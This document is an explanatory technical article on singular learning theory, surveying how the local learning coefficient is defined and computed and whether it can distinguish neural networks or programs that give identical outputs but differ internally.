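# Can singular learning theory complexity measures detect internal change in a neural network that its behaviour does not reveal?

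## What the local learning coefficient measures, and what a test of behaviour leaves open

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed the theory over some two decades. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how freely a model's parameters can change without making its predictions worse. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this for the parameter settings close to those of one particular network. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems use the LLC because it depends on more than the answers a network gives. Two networks can reach the same answers by different internal computations, and one network can reorganise itself during training while its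 scores stay the same. If the LLC changes in such cases, it could help detect internal differences that behaviour does not reveal.

Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, illustrates the problem with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a seven-hour clock, 5 + 4 makes 2. Two systems answer every such question correctly and with the same confidence, but one looks up the answer in a table with a separate entry for each of the 49 pairs, while the other applies a single rule to all of them. No question can distinguish the two systems, but changing their internals can. Overwriting one table entry changes only one answer, whereas altering the rule changes many answers together. The table allows far more independent changes of this kind than the rule does.

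### Three senses of "same behaviour"

The table and the rule agree completely. Most comparisons of real networks start from weaker agreement, and "the same behaviour" can mean three different things.

The weakest sense of "same behaviour" is *same loss*. The loss is the average penalty for wrong or unconfident answers, which training tries to reduce. Suppose one network gets only 2 + 3 wrong and another gets only 4 + 4 wrong, by the same margin. Their losses are equal, but asking either question would tell them apart.

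Two networks can also have the *same outputs on the tested inputs*, which means that they agree on every input someone has examined but may differ on others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a small example with a five-hour clock, where a table that stores three of the sums gives no coherent answer for the pair (2, 4), while the rule handles it like any other pair. Both would pass a test limited to the three stored sums. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives the general definition for tests of language models. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they lead to the same probability distribution over everything the evaluation can record. No decision rule that uses only those records can then distinguish them, and the equivalence implies nothing about inputs outside the test. Holding back some data for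 a final check does not solve this problem if those data come from the same source as the training data, because two mechanisms can agree on everything that source produces and differ on other inputs, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

The strongest claim is *same outputs on all inputs*. If it holds, no behavioural test can detect an internal change. For modular addition, we can establish it by checking every pair of inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to check, so establishing the claim requires a mathematical argument or a very small task.

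Each result discussed below falls under one of these three senses. When a detector separates two networks with the same loss, comparing their individual answers might have revealed the difference more easily. But no test of behaviour could reveal the difference when a detector separates networks that give the same outputs on all inputs.

### Varying the weights instead of the inputs

A behavioural test varies the inputs while holding the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) fixed, whereas the LLC varies the weights and holds the data fixed. It measures how well networks with slightly different weights perform, using the loss averaged over that data. Two networks with identical outputs can give different results when their weights are varied in this way, so the LLC could detect an internal difference that their behaviour does not reveal.

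The LLC still depends on the inputs, though. Wang and Murfet (2026) stress in *Patterning* that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each solution. The LLC is therefore a property of a network together with some data, and it is still defined by behaviour, but the behaviour of a whole neighbourhood of networks in parameter space.

The usual picture for this is the loss landscape. Each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground. The map has one dimension for each weight, so two weights give an ordinary map and three million weights give a map in three million dimensions. Training moves the network downhill, ideally to a local minimum, a point with no lower ground nearby. The minimum may be the bottom of a bowl, where every step away leads up, but often it is more like a point on the floor of a valley, where steps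 along the floor stay level.

This freedom is called degeneracy. A minimum is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged or raise it more slowly than the square of the distance moved. One common kind comes from the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive signals and blocks negative ones. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, calls this kind boring in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, because the architecture alone guarantees it. He is interested in the additional degeneracy, which differs in kind and amount between solutions to the same problem.

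Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters changes the predictions to first order (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). A model that fails either condition is singular. Much of classical statistics assumes regularity, including the result that uncertainty about the parameters takes the shape of a narrowing bell curve as data accumulate. Neural networks are singular, so they need a theory that doesn't assume regularity.

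### The definition, and four small cases

Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient for a whole model in 2001 and set out the theory in a 2009 book. Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the local version for neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023; conference version 2025) and proposed a way to estimate it by sampling nearby weights.

Their definition goes by volume. Take a local minimum w* and a ball around it that contains no lower point. Choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

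V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC. The whole number m is the multiplicity, and when it equals 1 the logarithm disappears. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so that plenty of nearly perfect neighbours remain. There is also a reading in terms of information: with m = 1, halving an already small tolerance costs λ further bits to say where in the ball the acceptable weights lie.

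Four loss functions simple enough to work out by hand show what the two numbers depend on. Each has a minimum of zero at the origin.

The function w₁² + w₂² is a round bowl with two weights. The points where it is below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1. For w², a bowl with one weight, the points below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. Each weight in a bowl adds 1/2 to λ, and a regular model with d weights has λ = d/2.

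The function w⁴ is flatter than w² near its minimum. Its interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When the tolerance ε is 0.0001, the interval is 0.2 long, compared with 0.02 for w².

The fourth case is w₁²w₂², where the loss is zero if either weight is zero, so the minimum is a cross made of the two axes. On the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, integrating gives the acceptable region around the cross an area of 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε). The second term dominates as ε shrinks. Hence λ = 1/2, as for a single weight in a bowl, and the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the region has an area of about 0.22, out of the square's 4, while the round bowl's disc has an area of 0.0003. Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of a hundred, but the cross-shaped region's area by a factor of only about seven.

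An older method uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose zero eigenvalues mark directions without curvature. When the loss is a plain sum of squares, λ is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues. In Murfet's example, the loss is a sum of squares of eight of the ten weights, so two directions are free and the LLC is 8/2 = 4. The table also includes w₁²w₂⁴, a loss that Lau and colleagues use as an illustration, for which half the count gives the wrong λ.

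| Loss near the origin | Leading term of V(ε) | λ | m | Half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The Hessian at the origin is zero for each of the last three losses. It is also zero for a loss that does not depend on its weights, for which the exponent would be 0. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this limitation to the order of the degeneracy, because the Hessian's rank does not distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one in which it stays constant.

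*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) treats a general family of functions that includes the products in the table. These products give a minimal test of the LLC as a detector. Suppose a network with two weights multiplies its input by w₁ and by the square of w₂, on a task where the right answer is always zero. With squared error and suitably scaled inputs, its loss is w₁²w₂⁴. One perfect solution has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Both output zero on every input. Near the first, the loss behaves like w₁² and the LLC is 1/2; near the second, it behaves like w₂⁴ and the LLC is 1/4. So the coefficient can differ between two networks with the same outputs on all inputs. If the network instead multiplies its input by w₁ and w₂, the loss is w₁²w₂² and the same two solutions exist. The LLC is now 1/2 at both, although a different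 weight is zero in each, so equal coefficients do not show that two networks work in the same way.

For more complicated losses, the calculation uses a theorem of algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of coordinates after which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) and so on, while the volume element gains factors u₁^(h₁), u₂^(h₂) and so on. The LLC is then the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that attain it. For the round bowl, the substitution w₁ = u, w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and contributes one factor of u to the volume, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. Finding such coordinates is hard in general. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial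 in two variables, but a network can have millions. Lau and colleagues also proved that the LLC does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so rescaling the weights cannot produce a spurious difference in it, as it can in measures of curvature.

The definition of the local learning coefficient applies only at local minima, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. Levine notes that at a saddle, where the loss decreases in some directions, the volume in the definition does not shrink to zero. He lists choosing a proper replacement as an open problem.

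### Free energy and the preference for degenerate solutions

Watanabe's reason for studying this exponent was its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all settings, and after n examples it reweights each setting by how well that setting predicted them. The outcome is the posterior. To find how much of the posterior belongs to a region U around a minimum w*, one integrates over the region:

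Z = ∫ exp(−n · L(w)) · φ(w) dw

Here L is the average loss on the n examples and φ is the prior. The free energy of the region is F = −log Z, so a region with lower free energy holds a larger share of the posterior.

A rough argument shows how λ gets in. Relative to the best point in the region, a setting with excess loss e counts with weight exp(−n·e), which is close to 1 as long as e is well below 1/n and close to 0 once e is well above it. The integral therefore comes to about exp(−n · L(w*)) times the volume of weights within 1/n of the minimum, and that volume is V(1/n), or roughly n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

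F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n

with an error that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Watanabe proved this properly, random fluctuations of the data included. The local form needs some conditions. The minimum must be at least as degenerate as any equally good point close by, and a technical bound on the variance of the loss must hold. Lau and colleagues say that the bound is automatic when the model can represent the truth exactly, and that nobody knows how reasonable it is for real data.

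Bayesian learning favours the more degenerate of two solutions with equal loss. Their n · L terms cancel, so the more degenerate solution, which has the lower LLC, has the lower free energy. The odds in its favour grow like n raised to the difference between the coefficients. For a difference of 1/2 and ten thousand examples, the odds are a hundred to one, ignoring the formula's smaller terms.

When the losses differ, the outcome depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a loss higher by 0.001 and an LLC lower by 5. With few examples, the LLC term outweighs the loss term, and the posterior concentrates on this less accurate, more degenerate solution. The loss term grows faster as examples are added. If only these two leading terms are counted, the posterior switches to the more accurate, less degenerate solution at about 54,500 examples. Hoogland and colleagues use such switches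 as a model for stages in a network's training, but warn that lower-order terms may also affect which solution the posterior favours.

As defined, the LLC measures complexity relative to a given architecture, so a lower LLC does not always mean a simpler algorithm, and the rule need not score below the table. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ · f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) · f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. When the identity is the right answer, the solution is at w = 1 and has an LLC of 1/2. When the table is the right answer, the solution is at w = 0 and has an LLC of 1/16, because the loss there rises only as the sixteenth power of w. The lookup table is by far the more complicated function, but this model needs less precision in w to implement it. They admit that the example is contrived, and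 conjecture that in real neural networks the LLC may track something less dependent on the model.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The standard method for training large networks is stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. It repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. This procedure has no posterior, and Watanabe's theorem does not cover it. Wang and Murfet say that the correspondence between Bayesian learning and gradient training "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", though one with some theoretical and experimental support. Levine calls it a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that experiments have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its relation to stages in gradient training is conjectural.

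Larsson sees little reason in advance for gradient descent to favour degenerate solutions, but he offers a partial explanation of why it might. He models training as a continuous random motion with a strong pull towards zero loss, and works out how the motion should drift once it reaches the set of zero-loss solutions. It should drift towards the more degenerate parts of that set, with a pull that grows without limit close to them. He has not proved that the motion converges to the limit he describes, and he simplifies the noise in actual training by making it equally strong in every direction.

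Even a full proof of the preference would not establish when a network changes solutions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats preference and timing separately in grokking, the sudden improvement on unseen examples that some networks show long after fitting their training data. In this account, the LLC ranks the memorising and generalising solutions, and the dynamics of the optimiser govern when a network moves from one to the other.

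Detection doesn't require most of this. The LLC of a network at a minimum depends on the loss around those weights, whether gradient descent, a Bayesian sampler or a programmer put them there. The hypothesis is needed only to claim further that training will tend towards low coefficients, or that a network changed *because* a more degenerate solution was reachable.

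## Which internal differences the coefficient can register in principle

An ordinary linear network with three weights can also have two perfect solutions with different LLCs. The network takes a number x and multiplies it by a in its first layer. Its second layer multiplies the result by b₁ for one output and by b₂ for the other:

f(x) = (a·b₁·x, a·b₂·x)

The target for both outputs is always zero. With squared error, and inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the loss is a²(b₁² + b₂²). It is zero whenever all the weights in either layer are zero.

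If the first layer is off and the second is on, with a = 0 and b = (1, 0), then b₁² + b₂² stays close to 1 nearby, so the loss behaves like a² and the LLC is 1/2. If instead the first layer is on and the second is off, with a = 1 and b = (0, 0), the loss behaves like the round bowl b₁² + b₂² and the LLC is 1. The two networks give the same outputs on all inputs, but their coefficients differ because one weight has to stay small to keep the first network nearly perfect, compared with two for the second. With ten outputs, the coefficients would be 1/2 and 5.

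The first network can also turn into the second without any change in its outputs, if b shrinks to zero while a stays at zero, and a then rises to 1. The LLC stays at 1/2 throughout the first step, including the point where both layers are zero. (There the substitution b₁ = u, b₂ = uv turns the loss into a²u²(1 + v²), and the smallest ratio is 1/2.) The LLC becomes 1 as soon as a leaves zero. The loss is flat throughout both steps, and the LLC registers only the second.

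If we remove one of the two outputs, the loss becomes a²b², which has the same form as the w₁²w₂² example. The LLC is then 1/2 whichever layer is off, so it no longer registers the difference between the two cases. Whether the LLC registers a difference therefore depends partly on how many outputs the network has, which has little to do with the difference itself.

Larger linear networks behave the same way. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) use deep linear networks that compute the same map but have different exact LLCs, depending on how many independent directions each stretch of layers passes on. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) proved in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that when the layers must multiply to zero, the lowest LLC is half the number of independent conditions this places on the weights. In the small network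 above, a = 0 is a single condition, so the lowest LLC is 1/2.

Still, a layer that is off hardly counts as an algorithm, so testing whether the LLC can distinguish between algorithms requires a setting where the algorithms are explicit.

### Programs as points in a continuous space

Turing machines provide such a setting. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite table of instructions. For each state and each symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether the head moves left, right or not at all. A universal machine can simulate any Turing machine by looking up the entries of that machine's table on a separate tape.

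Programs of this kind are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly, as the LLC requires. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) solves this by replacing each entry in the table with a probability distribution over possible entries, which the universal machine samples afresh every time it uses the entry. An ordinary program is the special case where each distribution puts all its weight on a single entry, and changing it slightly introduces a small probability of misreading some entries. With three symbols and two states, the space of these "noisy" programs has 30 dimensions.

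The universal machine runs the program for a fixed number of steps, and its final state, accept or reject, is the answer. The loss is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, with a tiny fixed chance of error mixed in so that it never becomes infinite. Near a correct program, the excess loss stays within constant factors of a simpler function,

H(w) = E[p(wrong answer | x, w)²]

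where E averages over the inputs x. Constant factors do not affect how the volume scales, so H gives the same LLC as the loss.

### From misreadings to geometry

Murfet and Troiani borrow the term *error syndrome* from the theory of error-correcting codes. Here it means a record of which look-ups went wrong during a run and what each returned instead. The simplest syndromes, which contain a single wrong look-up, determine the curvature of H.

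Number the possible misreadings from 1 to d, and let wᵢ be the probability of misreading i each time the machine uses the entry concerned. The *influence function* gᵢ(x) counts the uses at which that one misreading would turn the right answer for input x into a wrong one. When all the wᵢ are small, two misreadings in one run are much rarer than one, so

p(wrong answer | x, w) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + g₂(x)w₂ + … + g_d(x)w_d

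Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives H to second order, so the Hessian entry for wᵢ and wⱼ is 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)]. This entry is positive when the two misreadings harm the same inputs and zero when they never harm the same input.

The program is therefore a nondegenerate point exactly when its influence functions are linearly independent. The curvature along a direction v in the space of noisy programs is 2E[(v₁g₁ + … + v_dg_d)²]. This is an average of squares, so it is zero only if the sum inside is zero on every input that occurs. A direction thus has no curvature exactly when it gives a linear relation between the influence functions. In a nondegenerate program, each misreading has a harmful effect across inputs that no linear combination of the other misreadings' effects can reproduce.

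Beyond the second order, the Taylor series of H at the program also involves syndromes with several misreadings. Murfet and Troiani prove that averaged products of syndrome counts determine every coefficient in the series. This is their main result because it connects the shape of the loss to events in the program's execution.

### Error correction and unused instructions

A program that can recover from its own misreadings has a flatter loss. Suppose a program depends on one entry, which it misreads with probability w. If it reads the entry once, it errs with probability w, so H is w² and the LLC is 1/2. If another program reads the same entry three times and takes the majority result, it errs only when at least two readings fail, which has a probability of about 3w². H is then about 9w⁴, and the LLC is 1/4. Neither program errs when w is zero, so they give identical answers but have different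 LLCs.

In general, suppose that a program still answers correctly after any C misreadings. All terms in p(wrong answer) up to order C vanish, and H has no terms below order 2(C + 1). Every noisy program within a distance r of the original then has an H of at most a constant times r^(2(C+1)). For a tolerance ε, the acceptable region contains a ball whose radius is proportional to ε^(1/(2(C+1))). In d dimensions the volume of that ball scales as ε^(d/(2(C+1))), which gives

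λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

No program in this set-up can correct every possible misreading, because a machine that misreads the state it should enter at its last step has no later step in which to correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore choose a set of permitted misreadings and fix all other entries. Their bound applies to the LLC computed in that smaller space, with d equal to its dimension, and they make no claim about the full space. In neural network terms, it bounds a weight-refined LLC, where only some of the weights may vary. The bound also works in one direction only, because a program can have a low LLC without correcting any errors.

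Instructions that a program never uses are another source of degeneracy. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021), an earlier paper on the same construction, proved that the LLC at a program is at most half the number of parameters in the instructions for the symbols and states it uses, because all other instructions can vary freely. For example, a program that uses three symbols and two states can be placed in a space that allows three symbols and six states. The space has 162 dimensions, so a nondegenerate point would have an LLC of 81, but the bound for this program is 27. Clift and colleagues relate the bound to program length but stress that the LLC is finer than length because it also depends on how a program uses each symbol and state.

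### Two machines that look for an A

Both papers work through a task called detectA, in which the machine should accept a string of As and Bs if it contains at least one A. Murfet and Troiani compare two programs for the task. One moves to the right past each B until it finds an A, then accepts and stays where it is. The other, found by an automated search, erases letters as it goes and keeps moving after accepting.

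The comparison covers only one misreading, in which the machine reads an A but stays in the reject state. Each machine runs for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. In both machines, this misreading can make the answer wrong only for BA, where the A is read on the last step. The machines have identical influence functions and the same LLC of 1/2 in this one direction. This is a *miss*, a difference of algorithm without a difference in the coefficient. Murfet and Troiani do not calculate the full LLC of either machine, so this pair of machines is not yet evidence that the LLC distinguishes two programs for a natural task.

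For the first machine, they examine all 30 possible misreadings. On these six strings, 24 of the misreadings never change the answer when only one occurs at a time. The table gives the influence functions of the other six misreadings.

| Situation | Misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank, rejecting | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, rejecting | Keeps rejecting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
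| A, accepting | Rejects | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, rejecting | Accepts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B, rejecting | Head stays instead of moving right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, rejecting | Head moves left instead of right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these misreadings harm only BA: failing to accept the A, staying put after the B, and moving left after the B. Their rows are multiples of one another, which leaves four independent rows, so H curves in four of the 30 directions. For the 24 harmless misreadings, the error-correction bound with C = 1 gives a restricted LLC of at most 6, compared with 12 for half the dimension. Murfet and Troiani give an example of two harmless misreadings that together produce a wrong answer, so the program can't correct every pair.

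The table fits what one would expect of the program. Rejecting after an A has already appeared is an obvious way to get the answer wrong, and H is strongly curved in that direction. The choice of inputs largely explains why only four directions are curved, which Murfet and Troiani find remarkable. Six strings allow at most six independent functions, and because the columns for A, AB and AA are identical, the table can have at most four independent rows. A test with longer strings and more steps could make further instructions matter.

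Clift and colleagues had earlier sampled the detectA posterior with strings of four to ten letters. Their estimates of the learning coefficient for the whole task ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on the maximum string length and the sampling temperature. A regular model with 30 parameters would have a coefficient of 15, so the lower estimates support the claim that the problem is degenerate. But Clift and colleagues describe the estimates as rough, and some have standard deviations above 2, which makes them too imprecise for comparing programs.

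### Structural Bayesianism

Two correct programs fit every dataset equally well, so the posterior comes to favour the one with the lower LLC, as it does for any two solutions with equal loss. Murfet and Troiani write that the favoured programs "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*". On the view they draw from this, which they call *structural Bayesianism*, standard Bayesian model selection depends on how a model computes its predictions as well as on the predictions themselves, so it can prefer one internal structure to another.

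Data can favour one of two programs that always give the same outputs, because the posterior weighs the whole neighbourhood around each program, and the noisy versions of the two programs give different outputs. A program whose noisy versions still give accurate outputs gains weight from all of them.

"Properly" seems too strong, because the mathematics favours tolerance of small errors, as defined by a particular noise model. Murfet and Troiani treat the LLC as a starting point for the theory, since they expect the smaller terms of the free energy to matter for programs too.

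They extend the idea to neural networks only as a hypothesis. Their theorem depends on each direction in the space of noisy programs being a specific misreading with a specific effect on the run. They warn that other ways of making programs continuous will generally lack this link between small changes and meaningful changes to the computation. A small change to one weight of a neural network alters the computation, but no theorem yet describes such changes as precisely as error syndromes describe misreadings.

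### Does the geometry depend on the encoding?

All these results depend on how the program is written down and run, as Murfet and Troiani accept in an appendix of questions and answers. They describe a universal machine that recognises a certain part of a program, skips it, and takes the result from a built-in table. Misreadings in the skipped part then have no effect, so the geometry does not reflect the structure there. They conclude that internal structure belongs to the whole process of running the instructions, not to the table of instructions alone.

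Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, also depends on the choice of universal machine, but a theorem limits the difference between any two machines to a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no similar result for the geometry, and say it is unclear what such a result could state. Clift and colleagues had suggested taking advantage of the dependence by adding subroutines to the universal machine, which amounts to offering a higher-level programming language, and designing that language so that good programs become easier to find.

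This dependence matters less when two networks share an architecture, because the same rules turn both sets of weights into outputs. It matters more for claims about an abstract algorithm or comparisons between architectures. Even within one architecture, a researcher must decide which weight changes to consider, for example by specifying an implementation chart (a family of small changes to a mechanism).

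In the appendix, Murfet and Troiani also consider whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. Formally it does, because syndrome counts determine every Taylor coefficient of H, but they suspect that this answer is too strong. Nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure, so there is no independent standard to compare the geometry with. They rely instead on examples where a recognisable feature of a program, such as error correction, has a recognisable effect on H. They also concede that fixing the number of steps is a limitation, because a program that normally halts may run indefinitely after a misreading.

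### What unequal and equal coefficients imply

If two networks share an architecture, a loss and a data distribution but have different exact LLCs, then no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can turn the loss around one into the loss around the other, because such a change would preserve the LLC. In particular, the second network cannot be a copy of the first with its hidden units reordered. However, this difference in local geometry may not matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses.

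The local learning coefficient (LLC) can differ between networks that compute the same function. One example is a network with one input, one output and two tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function), on a task that needs only one of them. If the spare unit's output weight is zero, the unit has no effect, whatever its input weight. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives formulas for networks with more hidden units than their task requires. For this network, the formulas give an LLC of 3/2 when the spare unit's input weight is also zero, and 5/4 when it equals the working unit's input weight. The formulas are upper bounds in general, but both values are exact in this case.

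The numbers follow from two of the loss functions in the previous section. In both cases, the two weights of the working unit contribute 1 to the coefficient. The spare unit has input weight b and output weight c. When both are near zero, the unit adds roughly c·b·x to the output, so the loss behaves like c²b² and the spare unit contributes 1/2. When b differs from the working unit's input weight by a small amount δ, slight adjustments to the working unit can cancel the terms in c and cδ. The remaining term is proportional to cδ², so the loss behaves like c²δ⁴ and the spare unit contributes only 1/4.

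Deleting the spare unit from either network leaves the same one-unit network, so the two use the same algorithm in any ordinary sense, but their LLCs differ. If a network moved from one arrangement to the other during training, its LLC would change without a change of algorithm, which would be a *false alarm*.

Equal coefficients imply even less, because different algorithms can share a value. In the detectA space, each of the six combinations of symbol and state has 18 possible instructions, so there are 18⁶ (about 34 million) programs. Every correct program has an LLC between 0 and 15. Wherever the excess loss is locally a sum of squares, the LLC must be a multiple of 1/2, which leaves 31 possible values, too few to give each algorithm a different one.

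The LLC can also omit structure present in the rest of the geometry. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two classes and then handles each class with its own set of instructions. A misreading in one set cannot cause an error on an input from the other class, so the product gᵢgⱼ is zero on every input whenever i and j belong to different sets. The Hessian then has blocks of zeros, which Murfet and Troiani call the geometric signature of control flow. But any two nondegenerate programs with d parameters have the same LLC, d/2, even if only one of them branches.

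## Choosing the loss, the inputs and the weight changes to be considered

A network's LLC is undefined until someone chooses a loss, the inputs to average it over, and which weight changes count as nearby. The detectA results depended on the choice of test strings and permitted misreadings. Such choices can matter more in trained networks. With the same weights, the predictions of one small network for modular addition, described below, can change in 294 independent ways under one choice and 6 under another.

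### Comparing a network with its own answers

Networks that make different mistakes can have the same ordinary loss. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and outputs cos θ for one input and sin θ for another, and the correct output for both is 0. The squared errors add up to 1 for every θ, but at θ = 0 the model gets only the first input wrong, and at θ = 90° only the second. Because the loss never changes, the LLC is 0, as it would be if the weight had no effect on the outputs. The ordinary LLC therefore treats some weight changes that alter the network's function as if they left it unchanged.

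When a network fits every label exactly, any nearby weights with the same loss must give the same answers. In language models, which never reach the lowest possible loss on real text, nearby weights can have the same loss but give different answers.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed comparing each neighbouring network with the original network instead of with the labels. They call the result the *behavioural loss*:

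L_B(w) = average over x in D of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖²

Here f_w* is the network under study, f_w is a neighbour with slightly different weights, and D is the training data. In the example above, with θ = 0 as the original network, the two squared differences add up to 2 − 2cos θ. This is close to θ² for small θ, so the behavioural LLC is 1/2. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

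The behavioural loss is never negative and is zero at the network's own weights, so those weights are always a minimum, even in the middle of training, when the ordinary LLC may be undefined. But the behavioural LLC is less closely connected to learning, because Watanabe's free energy formula would now describe a Bayesian learner whose labels came from the network under study. A low behavioural LLC is therefore no longer a reason to expect training to favour a solution, but a detector does not need that connection to learning.

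Bushnaq and colleagues also state that the behavioural LLC is at least as high as the ordinary one, because giving the same answers is a stricter requirement than having the same loss. That is not true in general. Suppose a model with one weight outputs θ² and the right answer is −1. The loss is (θ² + 1)², which exceeds its minimum by about 2θ², so the ordinary LLC is 1/2. The behavioural loss at θ = 0 is θ⁴, so the behavioural LLC is 1/4. The cosine example went the other way, which means that neither coefficient is a bound on the other and that a study has to say which of them it uses.

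### Stopping at a finite tolerance

The definition of the LLC lets the tolerance ε go to zero, so only exact degeneracy counts. After a finite amount of training, however, a network computes something like an algorithm plus noise. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a transformer trained on modular addition that has parts whose removal *improves* the loss. If two such networks agree once those parts are gone, they would like to say that the two implement the same function up to noise. They therefore evaluate the scaling of the volume at a chosen tolerance:

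λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

The paper's example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms both equal c⁴ at w = c. (The paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4), apparently a slip.) λ(ε) is about 1/4 when ε is well above c⁴, because the fourth power dominates, and about 1/2 when ε is well below c⁴, because the quadratic term dominates. With c = 0.1, the change comes at an ε of around 0.0001. The exact LLC is 1/2 for every nonzero c.

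Bushnaq and colleagues define a network's *effective parameter count* as twice λ(ε) for the behavioural loss. They have no general rule for choosing ε, but suggest matching it to the question. For several networks trained on the same task from different random starts, ε might be about as large as the variation between them.

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* makes the stronger claim that the true limit holds nontrivial information only for idealised networks, because any randomness in training destroys exact degeneracy. But training cannot destroy some degeneracy, such as the freedom to rescale the weights into and out of a ReLU. The claim is more plausible for the additional degeneracy that differs between solutions, which is the kind a detector needs.

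Later work has taken up parts of the 2024 proposal. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the volume of the region around a network's trained weights where the outputs stay within a fixed KL divergence of the trained network's outputs, usually 0.01 nats. They note that this criterion is similar to the behavioural loss. They draw rays in random directions from the trained weights, find where each ray crosses the cutoff, and compute the volume from the rays' lengths. They scale the volume by the distribution used to initialise the network, which gives the probability that a random initialisation falls in the region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

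When Scherlis and Belrose varied the cutoff, the volume scaled with an exponent of about n/2 for a network with n weights, as it would if the network had no degeneracy. They suspect that the KL divergence is less singular than the training loss, or that their weighting cuts off the flat directions. Measuring along random rays may also contribute. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second weight has no effect, the acceptable region inside a fixed box is a strip whose area shrinks like √ε. But a random ray almost always has some component along w₁, so for small ε its length within the strip shrinks like √ε. The method computes area from the squared length, which shrinks like ε. A limited number of rays would therefore give an exponent of 1, which is n/2, instead of the correct 1/2. So this result does not establish that the behavioural LLC of a real network is close to n/2.

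Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, kept the ordinary loss but used a finite tolerance. They compressed Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters until the loss had risen by a set amount, and compared how far each could be compressed with its estimated LLC. Models with higher estimates could be compressed less. When the models were compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was linear over a large part of training. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect how precisely a network's weights must be specified, but it does not solve the cosine problem, because a compressed network with nearly the same loss may give different answers.

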